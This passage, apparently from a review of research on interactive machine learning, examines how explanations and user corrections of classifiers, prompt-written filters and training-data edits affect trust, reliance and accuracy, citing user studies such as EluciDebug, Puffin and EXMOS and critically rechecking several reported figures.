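But the image and text experiments differed in more than subjectivity. People looked at photographs in the image experiment and read textbook passages in the text experiments. Everyone in the text experiments saw explanations of the program's predictions, while people in the image experiment saw only boxes that didn't explain anything. The comparison groups also did different things, since even the least involved people in the image experiment marked every photograph as right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly. To test their explanation, they would need to keep the task the same and change only whether a correction had one right answer.

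Existing results suggest that the objectivity of the categories doesn't fully explain how corrections affect trust. In the text experiments, one group corrected the subject of each passage, which was plainly either history or computer science, and its trust was not significantly lower. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, people corrected an equally objective category, hockey or baseball, and trusted the weak program more as a result.

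I think the amount of extra work is at least as plausible an explanation. Drawing boxes takes longer than marking a photograph as wrong. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, even people who couldn't give feedback to the program told the researchers each message's category, so correcting the category added almost no work. Timing may also matter. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants rated the program while still looking forward to an improvement, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues' participants had already seen three rounds of mistakes.

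Asking people for feedback can increase their sense of control but make a program less usable. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people in which an invitation to give feedback increased participants' sense of agency, and those who felt more agency also behaved with more trust. But the invitation made the program less usable for white participants when its performance showed no racial bias. As with the strong email program, people may see little reason to correct something that already works for them.

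### Trust that follows accuracy

Explanations can help people tell good programs from bad ones, as they did in Ghai and colleagues' income study and Teso and Kersting's questionnaire. A comparison of Smith-Renner and colleagues' two experiments suggests the same. Among people who saw explanations, the share who trusted the strong program was 38 to 43 percentage points higher than the share who trusted the weak one, whatever feedback they could give.

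Without explanations or feedback, the gap in trust between the strong and weak programs was 33 points. It disappeared when people saw no explanations but gave feedback by naming words, and slightly more of them trusted the weak program (77%) than the strong one (63%). That difference is only about four people, and those rating the weak program may reasonably have been thinking of the improved version they expected. Still, this was the version people found most pleasant to use with the weak program, and they had little sign that the program was weak. The lower trust that came with explanations may therefore have been a benefit.

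Researchers can measure calibration more directly by watching what people do when they disagree with a program. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) did this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Each person first decided alone, then saw a neural network's answer with ten highlighted words, and decided again. The network was right about 80% of the reviews.

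The researchers used two measures of appropriate reliance. The first is how often a person switched to the program's answer when she was initially wrong and the program was right. The second is how often she kept her own answer when she was right and the program was wrong. As an invented example, suppose she disagrees with the program about five reviews, and the program is right about four of them while she is right about the fifth. If she switches on two of those four, she scores 0.5 on the first measure. If she keeps her answer on the fifth, she scores 1 on the second. Someone who always accepts the program's answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so only a person who can tell the program's good advice from its bad advice does well on both.

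Three of the four groups did a debugging exercise between two sets of ten reviews. For each of eight more reviews, they corrected the highlighting and said whether the network's answer was right. They then learned whether it was and which highlights they should have changed. He and colleagues hoped that this would teach people when to believe the network. The fourth group judged the same number of reviews in the ordinary way, without being told the answers.

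| Debugging groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when the network was right and they were wrong | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the network was wrong | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The exercise didn't improve either measure of reliance, and the drop in correct answers was statistically significant. People also didn't get better at estimating the network's accuracy. Across all four groups, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 reviews out of ten, both before and after, but it had been right on eight. They thought they did better than the network once they had seen its advice, but they would have got more answers right by accepting all of it.

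The exercise might have discouraged people from relying on the network because the researchers had chosen the eight reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. They wanted to encourage critical thinking without revealing the network's usual accuracy, but people who had just seen it fail that often had good reason to trust it less. A debugging exercise with a typical sample of predictions might have worked better.

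The exercise may not have reduced reliance. When He and colleagues compared changes in reliance across all four groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant differences. Some of the drop may have come from tiredness, since sessions averaged 51 minutes instead of the planned 30.

He and colleagues also warn against showing a program's weaknesses first, because a bad first impression may last, but they found no significant effect of order in their own tests. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti and Tentori (2025) ran two studies with 713 people in all and found that the order of right and wrong explanations had only a limited effect on participants' agreement with a model.

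### Noticing when a correction has made things worse

In He and colleagues' exercise, the corrections never changed the network. When corrections do change a program, the user also has to decide whether to trust the new version, and people tend to assume that their feedback has helped.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this assumption with a simple game instead of a classifier. A computer-controlled player moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, 280 participants pointed out moves they would have made differently. The system then chose the pre-trained player that best matched all their corrections so far.

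In a group that had to accept every update, the new player improved on the old one in only 65% of cases, judged by average score over 18 grids. The other groups watched the two players side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the grid they had just corrected, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the two players' scores differed most.

When an update had made the player worse overall, people who saw the same grid again chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the contrasting grid. The researchers had told both groups that updates could do harm. People who saw the same grid still rated the demonstration higher for showing how their feedback had changed the player. They could see that their correction had worked on that grid, but they learned little about the other grids.

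People who saw contrasting grids also ended up with better players than those who accepted every update. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by letting their player take a turn or by playing themselves. Only in the contrasting group, people who let the player take the turn had significantly better players than people who played themselves, which is some evidence that their trust was well calibrated.

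Someone correcting an email program faces a similar problem. After removing "Friday", she will naturally look at the message that annoyed her, find it in the baseball folder and conclude that the correction worked. She would learn more from the other messages that EluciDebug marks in grey because their predicted folder has just changed. The game's designers could pick the most revealing grid because they knew how to score every move. An email program can find the messages that its old and new versions classify differently, but she has to judge which version was right.

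## How good are the corrections people give?

A user who compares two versions of her email program is checking whether her correction worked. That depends on whether she marked the right thing and whether marking it helps the program with new messages. A sensible correction may make the program worse, because a word that looks irrelevant can still be good evidence. The comparison doesn't show whether the explanation improved her correction, since a hockey fan may already know that days of the week are irrelevant.

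### Do people mark the right thing?

Researchers can score a correction only if they know the right answer, so Pesenti and colleagues used faces whose positions they knew. Their 713 participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box meant to mark it. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves but presented them as an AI model's work. Participants had six seconds to confirm each box or click where it should go. They couldn't resize it, so the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct area the box covered.

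The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people correct a program differently if its mistakes come early or late. In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs. The program's box was right in 24, covered a quarter of the correct area in eight and missed it completely in eight. The share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

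In the second experiment, 354 people checked two sets of 40 photographs. In the first set, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from everyone's feedback. All groups saw the same second set, with 60% of the boxes right.

The bottom row of the table gives the score someone would get by confirming every box without looking, calculated from the number of boxes of each kind.

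| Average score | First experiment | Second experiment, second set |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Easy photographs | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Difficult photographs | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Box already right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Box wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Confirming every box | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The order in which people saw the model's mistakes made little difference. Overall scores differed by no more than 0.01 between groups in either experiment, and the groups rated the model similarly for accuracy and trustworthiness. In the first experiment, people who saw most of the mistakes early were slightly less inclined to follow a wrong box on a difficult photograph. Their answers overlapped the wrong box by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.24 in the other groups. In the second experiment, order had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model, possibly because they reset their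 expectations after the supposed update. The study had enough participants for an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so it is unlikely to have missed a large one.

Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as high quality, which is fair for the easy photographs. On the difficult ones, participants did no better than someone who confirmed every box. They corrected many wrong boxes but also moved correct ones. In the first experiment, when the box on a difficult photograph was already correct, their answers covered only 0.67 of the correct area on average. Some of that loss may come from small adjustments, because participants were asked to move a box if it could be even slightly better.

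The task was also easier than most debugging. Pesenti and colleagues treat the box as an explanation of why a classifier decided that a picture contained a face, but their instructions described it as the model's answer, so participants only had to find the face. Someone judging an explanation has to decide whether a feature should count, which may not be clear from the item alone.

An earlier experiment found a larger effect of order. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to check whether cooks in 30 videos had followed kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched the videos with a program that recognised actions and objects. Four rules involved things the program recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly.

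Students who began with the rules the program handled well made significantly more mistakes than those who began with its weaknesses, apparently because the first group had come to rely on the program. The second group underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognised well.

Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the gap. Students who trusted the kitchen program could skip watching the videos, so a good first impression gave them a reason not to check. In the face experiments, the evidence was already on the screen, and confirming a box took as many clicks as moving it. The students also couldn't correct the kitchen program. Someone debugging an email program has the message on her screen but still has to read it, so a run of correct predictions could make her careless.

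### What if the subject is unfamiliar?

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested what happens when people know less about what they are checking than they do about faces. They showed 96 English speakers from the USA, the UK and Ireland a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. Half the digits were familiar Arabic numerals, and half were in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each classification came with three similar images from the training data as an explanation.

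Each person judged 21 classifications in each script, nine of which were wrong. They had seen a standard version of every digit, so they could compare shapes, but they didn't know how much handwriting varies in Kannada.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on a wrong classification | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
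| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong classifications (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The percentages leave out answers in the middle of the scale. When people gave a definite answer about a wrong Kannada classification, they accepted it more often than they rejected it. They didn't spend longer on these mistakes than on the familiar ones, and they found the explanations about equally helpful in both cases.

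The same people judged both scripts, so differences between participants can't explain the result. Ford and Keane also matched the images for visual similarity, although the Kannada digits may still have been harder to tell apart. The experiment supports limiting claims about non-expert debugging to people who know the subject, because someone who can't recognise a mistake won't correct it and may change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

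### When a sensible correction makes things worse

The crowd workers who deleted words from Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier improved it on new items. Ten workers each corrected the original, producing ten classifiers. Five people then corrected each of those, and five more corrected each of the resulting 50, producing 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose more when the program picked posts whose explanations covered many important words with little repetition than when it picked posts at random. Workers deleted about 200 words with the selected posts and 157 with the random ones.

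The researchers had also made their own version of the classifier by removing many of the unreliable words from the training data. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on the web pages but fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on newsgroup posts. Anyone who tested it only on newsgroup posts would have concluded that the changes made it worse. A word such as "Posting" is useful evidence in the newsgroups but misleading elsewhere, so whether deleting it helps depends on where people will use the classifier.

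This was a favourable case for non-experts, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Other words look just as wrong but are good evidence. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) give the example of "fit" in reviews of car products. It sounds like praise but is a sign of a complaint, because customers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.

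Suppose a program sorts such reviews into praise and complaints, and the word "fit" counts three to one for a complaint (the numbers are invented). A customer writes that a part was a perfect fit and easy to install. The other words count two to one for praise, so the overall odds are three to two for a complaint, and the program misclassifies the review. The user sees "fit" in the explanation, thinks it's absurd to count the word against the product, and deletes it. The odds become two to one for praise, and the program classifies the review correctly.

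Suppose 40 reviews, including this one, contain "fit" and have other words that count two to one for praise. If the program's odds are accurate, 24 are complaints and 16 are praise.

| | Program's answer for all 40 | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she deletes "fit" | Complaint | 24 | 16 |
| After she deletes "fit" | Praise | 16 | 24 |

Her correction repaired 16 reviews and spoiled 24, but she saw only one of the 16. Deleting "Friday" from the hockey program was a better idea because the word's odds came from a coincidence in ten messages. An explanation that shows only a word and its weight looks much the same in both cases. The user can't tell them apart without knowing whether the pattern holds in messages the program hasn't learned from.

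### Chasing a score

An obvious remedy is to show people the effect of a correction before they make it. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this by asking 25 people with some background in machine learning to improve a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. For each of 56 words, participants chose whether the classifier should keep using it. They saw ten extracts containing the word, and the classifier's F1 score with and without it on 100 reviews the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier retrained whenever they removed a word.

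Over the 56 choices, the average F1 score on those 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews, where participants never saw the score, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a change small enough to be chance. The improvement participants saw was therefore overfitting, meaning that the model came to suit those 100 reviews without getting better in general.

Overfitting can happen even if every score is correct. Suppose removing a word makes no real difference but tips two or three borderline reviews one way or the other. If someone keeps only the changes that raise the score, the score will climb, but the classifier will only have become better suited to those 100 reviews.

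Participants followed the scores only loosely, removing on average about 55% of the words that the scores suggested removing and 47% of the others. They relied more on whether a word sounded positive or negative. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues showed 100 crowd workers invented scores for an imaginary classifier. A word's emotional tone influenced these workers' choices about three times as strongly as its score did. People also took longer when the tone and the score conflicted, so a program might treat hesitation as a sign that someone needs more information.

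The experiment with the real classifier doesn't show that corrections did harm, since the drop on the other reviews was not significant. Participants removed only about 28 of about 6,460 words and phrases, so the classifier could still get similar evidence from many of the rest. Participants also saw no explanation of the classifier's predictions, and a non-expert might choose differently.

Wu and colleagues also ran 97,200 simulations with three types of classifier on film reviews, tweets and emails. Choosing words tended to raise F1 with 500 labelled items and lower it with 5,000. This fits the EluciDebug results, where word corrections seemed most useful to people with few labelled messages. A person's general knowledge fills gaps when there is little data, but as the data grows, the person is more likely to overrule something the classifier has learned correctly.

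One simulated user took the worst-classified text and changed words until the classifier got it right, much like the person who deleted "fit". The researchers expected this approach to do the most harm, but found no significant difference between it and two other approaches. However, the simulated user kept or rejected each set of changes according to the score on other texts, a protection that a real user may lack.

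### Did seeing the explanation help?

Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that deleted words without seeing explanations, so their results can't show how much the explanations contributed. Researchers could measure that contribution by giving two groups the same classifier, items, time and means of correction, and showing explanations to only one. They would then compare how often each group marked the right features and how well the corrected classifiers performed on new items. A third group could see randomly highlighted words, to test whether any benefit came from the content of the explanations or just from looking more carefully.

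Smith-Renner and colleagues came close to this when their participants named useful words with and without explanations, and the classifiers improved by similar amounts. But a hockey fan can name useful words from her own knowledge. An explanation may matter more for removing a shortcut, because people won't think to tell a religion classifier to ignore "Posting" unless they see that it uses the word.

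There is better evidence that explanations help people notice shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

| Students who | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
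| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The students were looking at the same pictures for a second time, which may account for some of the change. They also had more training than most users and didn't correct anything.

Nourani and colleagues compared a group of students who saw the kitchen program's explanations with a group who did not. The explanations showed which parts of a video the program had used and what it had recognised there. Students who saw them ran fewer searches but made about as many mistakes as the others. When the researchers asked the students to predict the program's answers, both groups were right about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the students with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

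Explanations can also make mistakes look more reasonable. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which two groups judged classifications of familiar digits. One group saw similar examples beside the classifications and the other did not. Both groups recognised the wrong classifications as wrong, but the group that saw examples considered them less wrong. The examples had no such effect on correct classifications. If this happens during debugging, a user might leave a mistake that she would have corrected without the explanation.

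### Catching bad corrections

A preview could have warned the person who deleted "fit". The program could list the other reviews that would change folders, rather than show a single score, and she would see complaints moving into the praise folder. It should also keep some sorted items out of the preview for a final check, or she may tailor her corrections to the same few examples. Setting items aside is hard with only ten sorted messages. Wu and colleagues suggest a reusable holdout, which allows repeated tests on the same items while limiting the risk of overfitting.

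The program could also explain why it uses a surprising word. Qu and colleagues tested ways of doing this with 300 crowd workers. Those who saw only a pie chart of how often a word appeared in positive and negative reviews could tell which kind the word predicted, but they didn't find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. The best results came from combining the chart with example reviews or typical phrases. A few extracts from reviews by customers whose parts didn't fit might stop someone deleting "fit".

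Wu and colleagues also suggest that programs treat corrections as uncertain evidence instead of commands. This would limit the damage from a bad correction, and it would suit cases where the user is partly repeating what she has just seen. Suppose she raises the weight of "canadian" because the bar chart already shows it as a strong hockey word. She has added no new knowledge, and a program that treats her change as independent evidence counts the same messages twice. But discounting corrections conflicts with EluciDebug's principle of always honouring feedback. A program would respect that principle if it warned her about the likely effect, made the change she asked for, and let her undo it.

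When several people correct the same classifier, voting can filter out individual mistakes. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of wrongly deleting a useful word, independently of the others. If the program deletes a word only when at least three people choose it, the chance of losing the useful word falls to about 6%. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test voting, but their workers agreed enough to make it practical. Of the roughly 200 words deleted with the selected posts, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

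Voting doesn't help when people share a misconception, and most people would probably think that the word "fit" is praise. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues pooled ten workers' answers to each question, but the resulting corrections made their abusive-language detector more biased. Other people's votes also can't help much with sorting Alice's email, because only she knows which of Bob's messages belong in her project folder.

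## When do examples, rules or written prompts serve users better?

Alice wants Bob's work messages in one folder and his hockey messages in another. She can now describe both folders in a prompt and have a large language model sort her mail, without labelling any messages first. Her prompt can also include things that a word-counting classifier can't use, such as why Bob is writing. Prompting is therefore an alternative to correcting a classifier's explanations, as are the older methods of labelling examples and writing fixed rules.

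### Three ways to build the same filter

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared labels, rules and prompts in an experiment with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants imagined running a YouTube channel and built filters to remove comments they didn't want. The comments came from three real videos about gun control. Each person first sorted 100 comments into "keep" and "remove", and the researchers set these aside to test the filters. Everyone then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

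- With labels, participants marked more comments as "keep" or "remove". A naive Bayes classifier learned from them and used active learning to choose the next ones.
- With rules, they listed words or combinations of words that a comment had to contain, plus any exceptions. A language model suggested similar words.
- With prompts, they described the unwanted comments in ordinary language and could add examples. A GPT-4 model from 2023 applied the description.

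None of the systems let people correct an explanation. The table shows the average differences between the finished filters, and asterisks mark those that were statistically significant.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with labels | +0.07 | +0.21* | +0.14* | 0.00 |
| Prompts compared with rules | −0.02 | +0.23* | +0.11* | 0.00 |
| Rules compared with labels | +0.10* | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

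Prompts had the best F1 scores because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but they were no more accurate overall. On average, participants wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 test comments, so prompts, with recall 0.23 higher than rules, caught about eight more of them. Since the total number of mistakes was about the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep. A user who minds both kinds of mistake equally would have done no better with prompts than with rules.

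Prompts improved mostly in the first few minutes, reaching on average 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. Rules kept catching more comments throughout the session, and the F1 advantage of prompts over rules shrank from 0.16 after five minutes to 0.11 after 15. Precision levelled off or fell slightly with both methods, because people tended to add descriptions of new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing their existing ones. Labels started with low precision and improved quickly, but never caught up with prompts or rules. A longer session might have changed the ranking of the three methods.

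The procedure may also have helped the prompt writers. They had just sorted 100 comments, which gave them a chance to work out what they disliked before putting it into words.

People read an average of 53 comments when they wrote prompts, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules. But they rated prompts and rules as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than labels. Deciding whether to keep one comment is easier than explaining a preference in general terms. When the researchers asked people which system they would use in real life, there was no clear favourite.

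Participants' choices depended on what they wanted to filter. Those with only a feeling about what they disliked found it easiest to label examples, while those with a clear, general preference, such as no hate speech, found it easiest to write prompts. People favoured rules for filtering a specific topic. One participant said that after a distressing event such as a bombing, a short list of words would be enough to avoid reading about it.

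Another participant worried that a classifier trained on labels might learn to associate the word "Texas" with unwanted comments if those comments happened to contain it. This is the same problem as "Friday" in the hockey folder, and the labelling system gave no explanation that would have revealed it.

### Where prompt writers got stuck

People who wrote prompts often saw that something was wrong but didn't know how to fix it. The model applied their descriptions broadly and was bad at judging degree, such as the difference between calling someone a fool and making a serious personal attack. A filter for harmful descriptions removed the comment "Jessica is the best". One person struggled to separate threats from comments that only contained "shoot" or "kill", which are hard to avoid under a video about guns. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter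 still let it through.

Many participants then fell back on the other methods. Some replaced their descriptions with lists of insults, hoping the model would also catch variant spellings but nothing else. Others pasted in more and more examples, which amounts to labelling. Current models probably misinterpret fewer descriptions than the 2023 model did. But no model can apply a distinction that the user hasn't made yet, and some participants were still deciding what they wanted.

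He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, studied whether people improve their prompts when they have no labelled examples to check against. The 20 participants were mostly graduate students who knew language models well but had little experience of labelling data. They wrote prompts for a model to sort tweets about COVID-19 into five grades, from very negative to very positive. In each round they looked at a sample of the model's answers and revised the prompt. At the end they labelled some tweets themselves, and the researchers used those labels to score the earlier prompts.

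After four or more rounds, only nine of the 20 had improved on their starting accuracy. The comparison should have favoured the later prompts, because people's final labels reflected what they wanted by the end of the session. DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, also did poorly, because people had checked too few answers for it to learn from.

Users who write prompts therefore still need labels, but far fewer of them. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), which is about labelling educational conversations, recommends keeping a set of labelled examples out of the prompt and choosing the prompt version that does best on them, even if it isn't the latest. It also suggests that further revision is unlikely to help once two revisions in a row have each improved agreement with human labels by less than 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most individual users couldn't measure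 so small an improvement, because with 50 examples a single changed answer moves accuracy by 0.02.

A tool can also show users the effect of revising a prompt. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a system that shows the results of the old and new prompts side by side on a growing set of test cases. One participant, who was writing community guidelines, said this helped them see what difference the new wording made.

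### A loop in which the model rewrites its instructions

In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) developed a method in which the user explains a mistake in words and the model rewrites the prompt. They built it into Puffin, a tool that helps YouTube creators sort their comments. Each Puffin filter has a description, a list of what to catch, a list of what not to catch, and four examples.

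The creator starts with a rough description or a sample comment, and the model drafts a fuller description. It then classifies each of her comments five times and takes the majority answer. Puffin has her label 20 comments, preferably ones where the five answers differ. The voting also makes the filter more consistent, though it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Suppose (the details are invented) that a filter for threats catches the comment "You killed it tonight!" under a hockey video. The creator can correct it as follows:

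1. She marks the comment as a mistake and chooses to fix it.
2. The model drafts several possible reasons why the comment doesn't belong, such as "The comment isn't aimed at a particular person."
3. She picks the closest reason and edits it to read "Violent words can be praise."
4. The model proposes several revisions, each of which adds or changes one item in the filter's lists. One revision adds praise to the things not to catch. Another narrows the definition of a threat to a stated intention to hurt someone.
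5. Puffin tries each revision on the comments she has already labelled. It estimates that the exception for praise would fix four mistakes and cause one, while the narrower definition would fix six and cause five.
6. She chooses the exception for praise, and Puffin uses the new instructions from then on.

If she has too many mistakes to go through singly, Puffin can group similar ones and propose revisions for a whole group.

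With the lists, as with EluciDebug's bar chart, the user reads and edits what controls the classifier. But a bar has a known effect on the calculation, whereas the user has to try a sentence to find out what it does. The estimates in step 5 partly make up for this.

In a laboratory test, 16 students revised a filter three times with this method. They also reviewed a version that an automatic method had revised using only their original 20 labels. Both versions started from the same filter and performed about equally well on 100 other comments.

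The paper reports that the interactive method raised the average F1 score from 0.710 to 0.756, but those figures can't be right. F1 never exceeds the mean of precision and recall, and the final averages for those, 0.717 and 0.599, have a mean of 0.658. The numbers make sense if the F1 and accuracy columns were swapped, in which case F1 rose from 0.570 to 0.638 and accuracy from 0.710 to 0.756. The improvement is statistically significant either way.

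All 16 participants preferred the interactive method, mainly because it gave them control, although they found it fairly mentally demanding. They also thought it improved their filters more than the automatic method did. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, but acknowledge that their effort may have biased their judgment.

Ten YouTube creators then used Puffin for three weeks. They made 41 filters, 23 for removing comments such as spam and personal attacks and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read, such as questions and video ideas. The total is weak evidence of demand, because the researchers had asked each creator to make at least one filter a week, which accounts for 30 of the 41. Six of the ten creators were interested in continuing, which is better evidence. Most of the others received so few comments that they could read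 them all.

The creators rated their filters highly, but the field study had no comparison group. Filters worked badly when the right answer depended on something outside the comment, such as what happened in the video. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught two commenters insulting each other, when she only wanted to catch insults aimed at her. The language model cost an estimated $20 to $30 per person per week, so the researchers initially loaded only each creator's latest 1,000 comments to save money.

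### Are the model's stated reasons true?

EluciDebug's explanations are sound because the program takes them from the same numbers it uses to make predictions. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues left such explanations out of the 2024 experiment because earlier research had found they could be inaccurate. Their program instead showed which of a person's prompts had removed a comment. It could do this reliably because it ran each prompt separately. Puffin did include the model's own explanations.

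It is hard to test whether such a self-explanation is faithful because, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, there is no record of a model's real reasons. Researchers instead check whether the explanation is consistent with what the model does.

One way is to ask the model for a small edit that would change its answer, then make the edit and see whether the answer changes. For "You killed it tonight!", the model might propose replacing "killed" with "nailed". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That rise must soon level off, since four doublings would take a model from 50% to 98%. The edits stayed close in meaning to the original text, so the larger models weren't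 succeeding by rewriting everything.

Passing the test shows that an edit is enough to change the answer, but other words may have mattered just as much. The larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, which may make a wrong explanation harder to doubt.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, which is closer to what a user needs. The observers were other language models. Explanations eliminated 11% to 36.5% of the observers' mistakes, depending on which model wrote the explanations. For example, an observer who was right in 70 of 100 cases without explanations would be right in about 80 with the best ones. Weak models gave less useful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, size made no consistent difference.

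Explanations in that study could still be plainly false. In one case, a model explained a decision about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, the model chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation.

A model's explanations can also contradict each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to decide whether two records described the same thing, say which features had mattered most, and say what change would alter their answer. ChatGPT-5, and especially Llama 3.1, often proposed changes to features they had rated less important. Claude 4.6 was more consistent. A user who corrected the top-rated feature might be correcting something that made little difference.

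These results support using a model's stated reason as a hint about what to try, as long as the user then tests the correction on other items. Puffin's loop offers some protection against wrong explanations, because its estimates depend on how a revised filter classifies the labelled comments and not on whether any explanation of the original mistake was true.

### Changing the training data

A prompt works well when a language model can read the text and someone can describe the category. Predicting diabetes is different, because the useful patterns are in past patients' records. In the EXMOS study, Bhattacharya and colleagues let healthcare workers drop a measurement from those records, set upper and lower limits to exclude extreme values, or approve automatic repairs for problems such as outliers. The data covered 768 patients and contained a suspicious number of zeros.

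The global explanations of the data showed how each measurement was distributed and pointed out problems. The global explanations of the model ranked the measurements by importance and listed decision rules. The table compares people who saw one kind of explanation with people who saw both.

| | Data | Model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who raised the classifier's accuracy | 59% | 40% | 89% |
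| Manual changes that raised accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic repairs that raised accuracy | 43% | 34% | 59% |

The success of the group that saw both is open to some doubt. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to the three versions and excluded 22 who didn't finish the tasks or questions. That left 18 in the group that saw both, and 25 and 27 in the others. If the groups began at similar sizes, the group that saw both lost the most people, and those who stayed may have been unusually able or motivated. Participants were also trying to maximise the same test score that the study reports, which risks the overfitting that Wu and colleagues found with film reviews.

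The difference between data and model explanations was not significant. The paper reports that 25 people saw the data explanations and 27 saw the model explanations, but the percentages in the top row fit whole numbers of people only if those group sizes are swapped.

Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers help explain the pattern. Sixteen found the model explanations insufficient on their own. A display of implausible values showed nurses what to change, but a ranking that showed glucose matters in diabetes only confirmed what they already knew. Six of the ten people who saw only model explanations worried that a wrong change could lead to poor predictions, and some participants suggested having a group of colleagues approve changes.

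EXMOS offered manual changes and automatic repairs together. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared them by giving each method to 37 people for ten minutes. Accuracy rose for 84% of those who made changes by hand and 67% of those who could only choose automatic repairs. The manual group clicked more but did not retrain the classifier significantly more often, so its better results did not come just from making more attempts. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Some people were uneasy about having so much control over medical data, and one warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky".

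People can also help to create data. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthcare workers to guide a program that invents patient records for groups with too few real ones. Such programs can produce impossible patients, like someone both obese and underweight, and participants could edit or delete these records. Twenty-four people raised the classifier's accuracy, by 2.1% on average. Nobody lowered it, although participants could discard a bad set of records before it did any harm.

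An automatic search raised accuracy by 0.86%. The paper reports that participants beat it by an average of 1.3%, but this seems to count only the 24 who improved the classifier. Including the other 11 would lower the average to about 0.6%. Those who succeeded focused more on diagnostic measurements, where the program apparently made more of its errors, but they didn't make significantly more edits than the others.

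### Choosing a method

A user with few examples will usually get a working classifier fastest by writing a prompt, if she can describe what she wants. If she can't, labelling 20 or so borderline items may help her find out. One of Puffin's creators thought he knew what he wanted until he had to label comments and realised that "I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences". Correcting word weights also works with few examples, and it needs only a small classifier that can run on her own computer. The evidence for choosing this method over a prompt is indirect, because Wang and colleagues' experiments did not include editable explanations of that kind.

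With many examples, an ordinary classifier trained on labels is hard to outperform, as the label-only group in the EluciDebug experiment showed once its classifiers could use every word. It also takes little compute to run on thousands of items, and labelling is the least demanding of the three methods in the 2024 comparison. Explanations are still worth checking for shortcuts. If they reveal faulty records, she should repair the data before collecting more labels.

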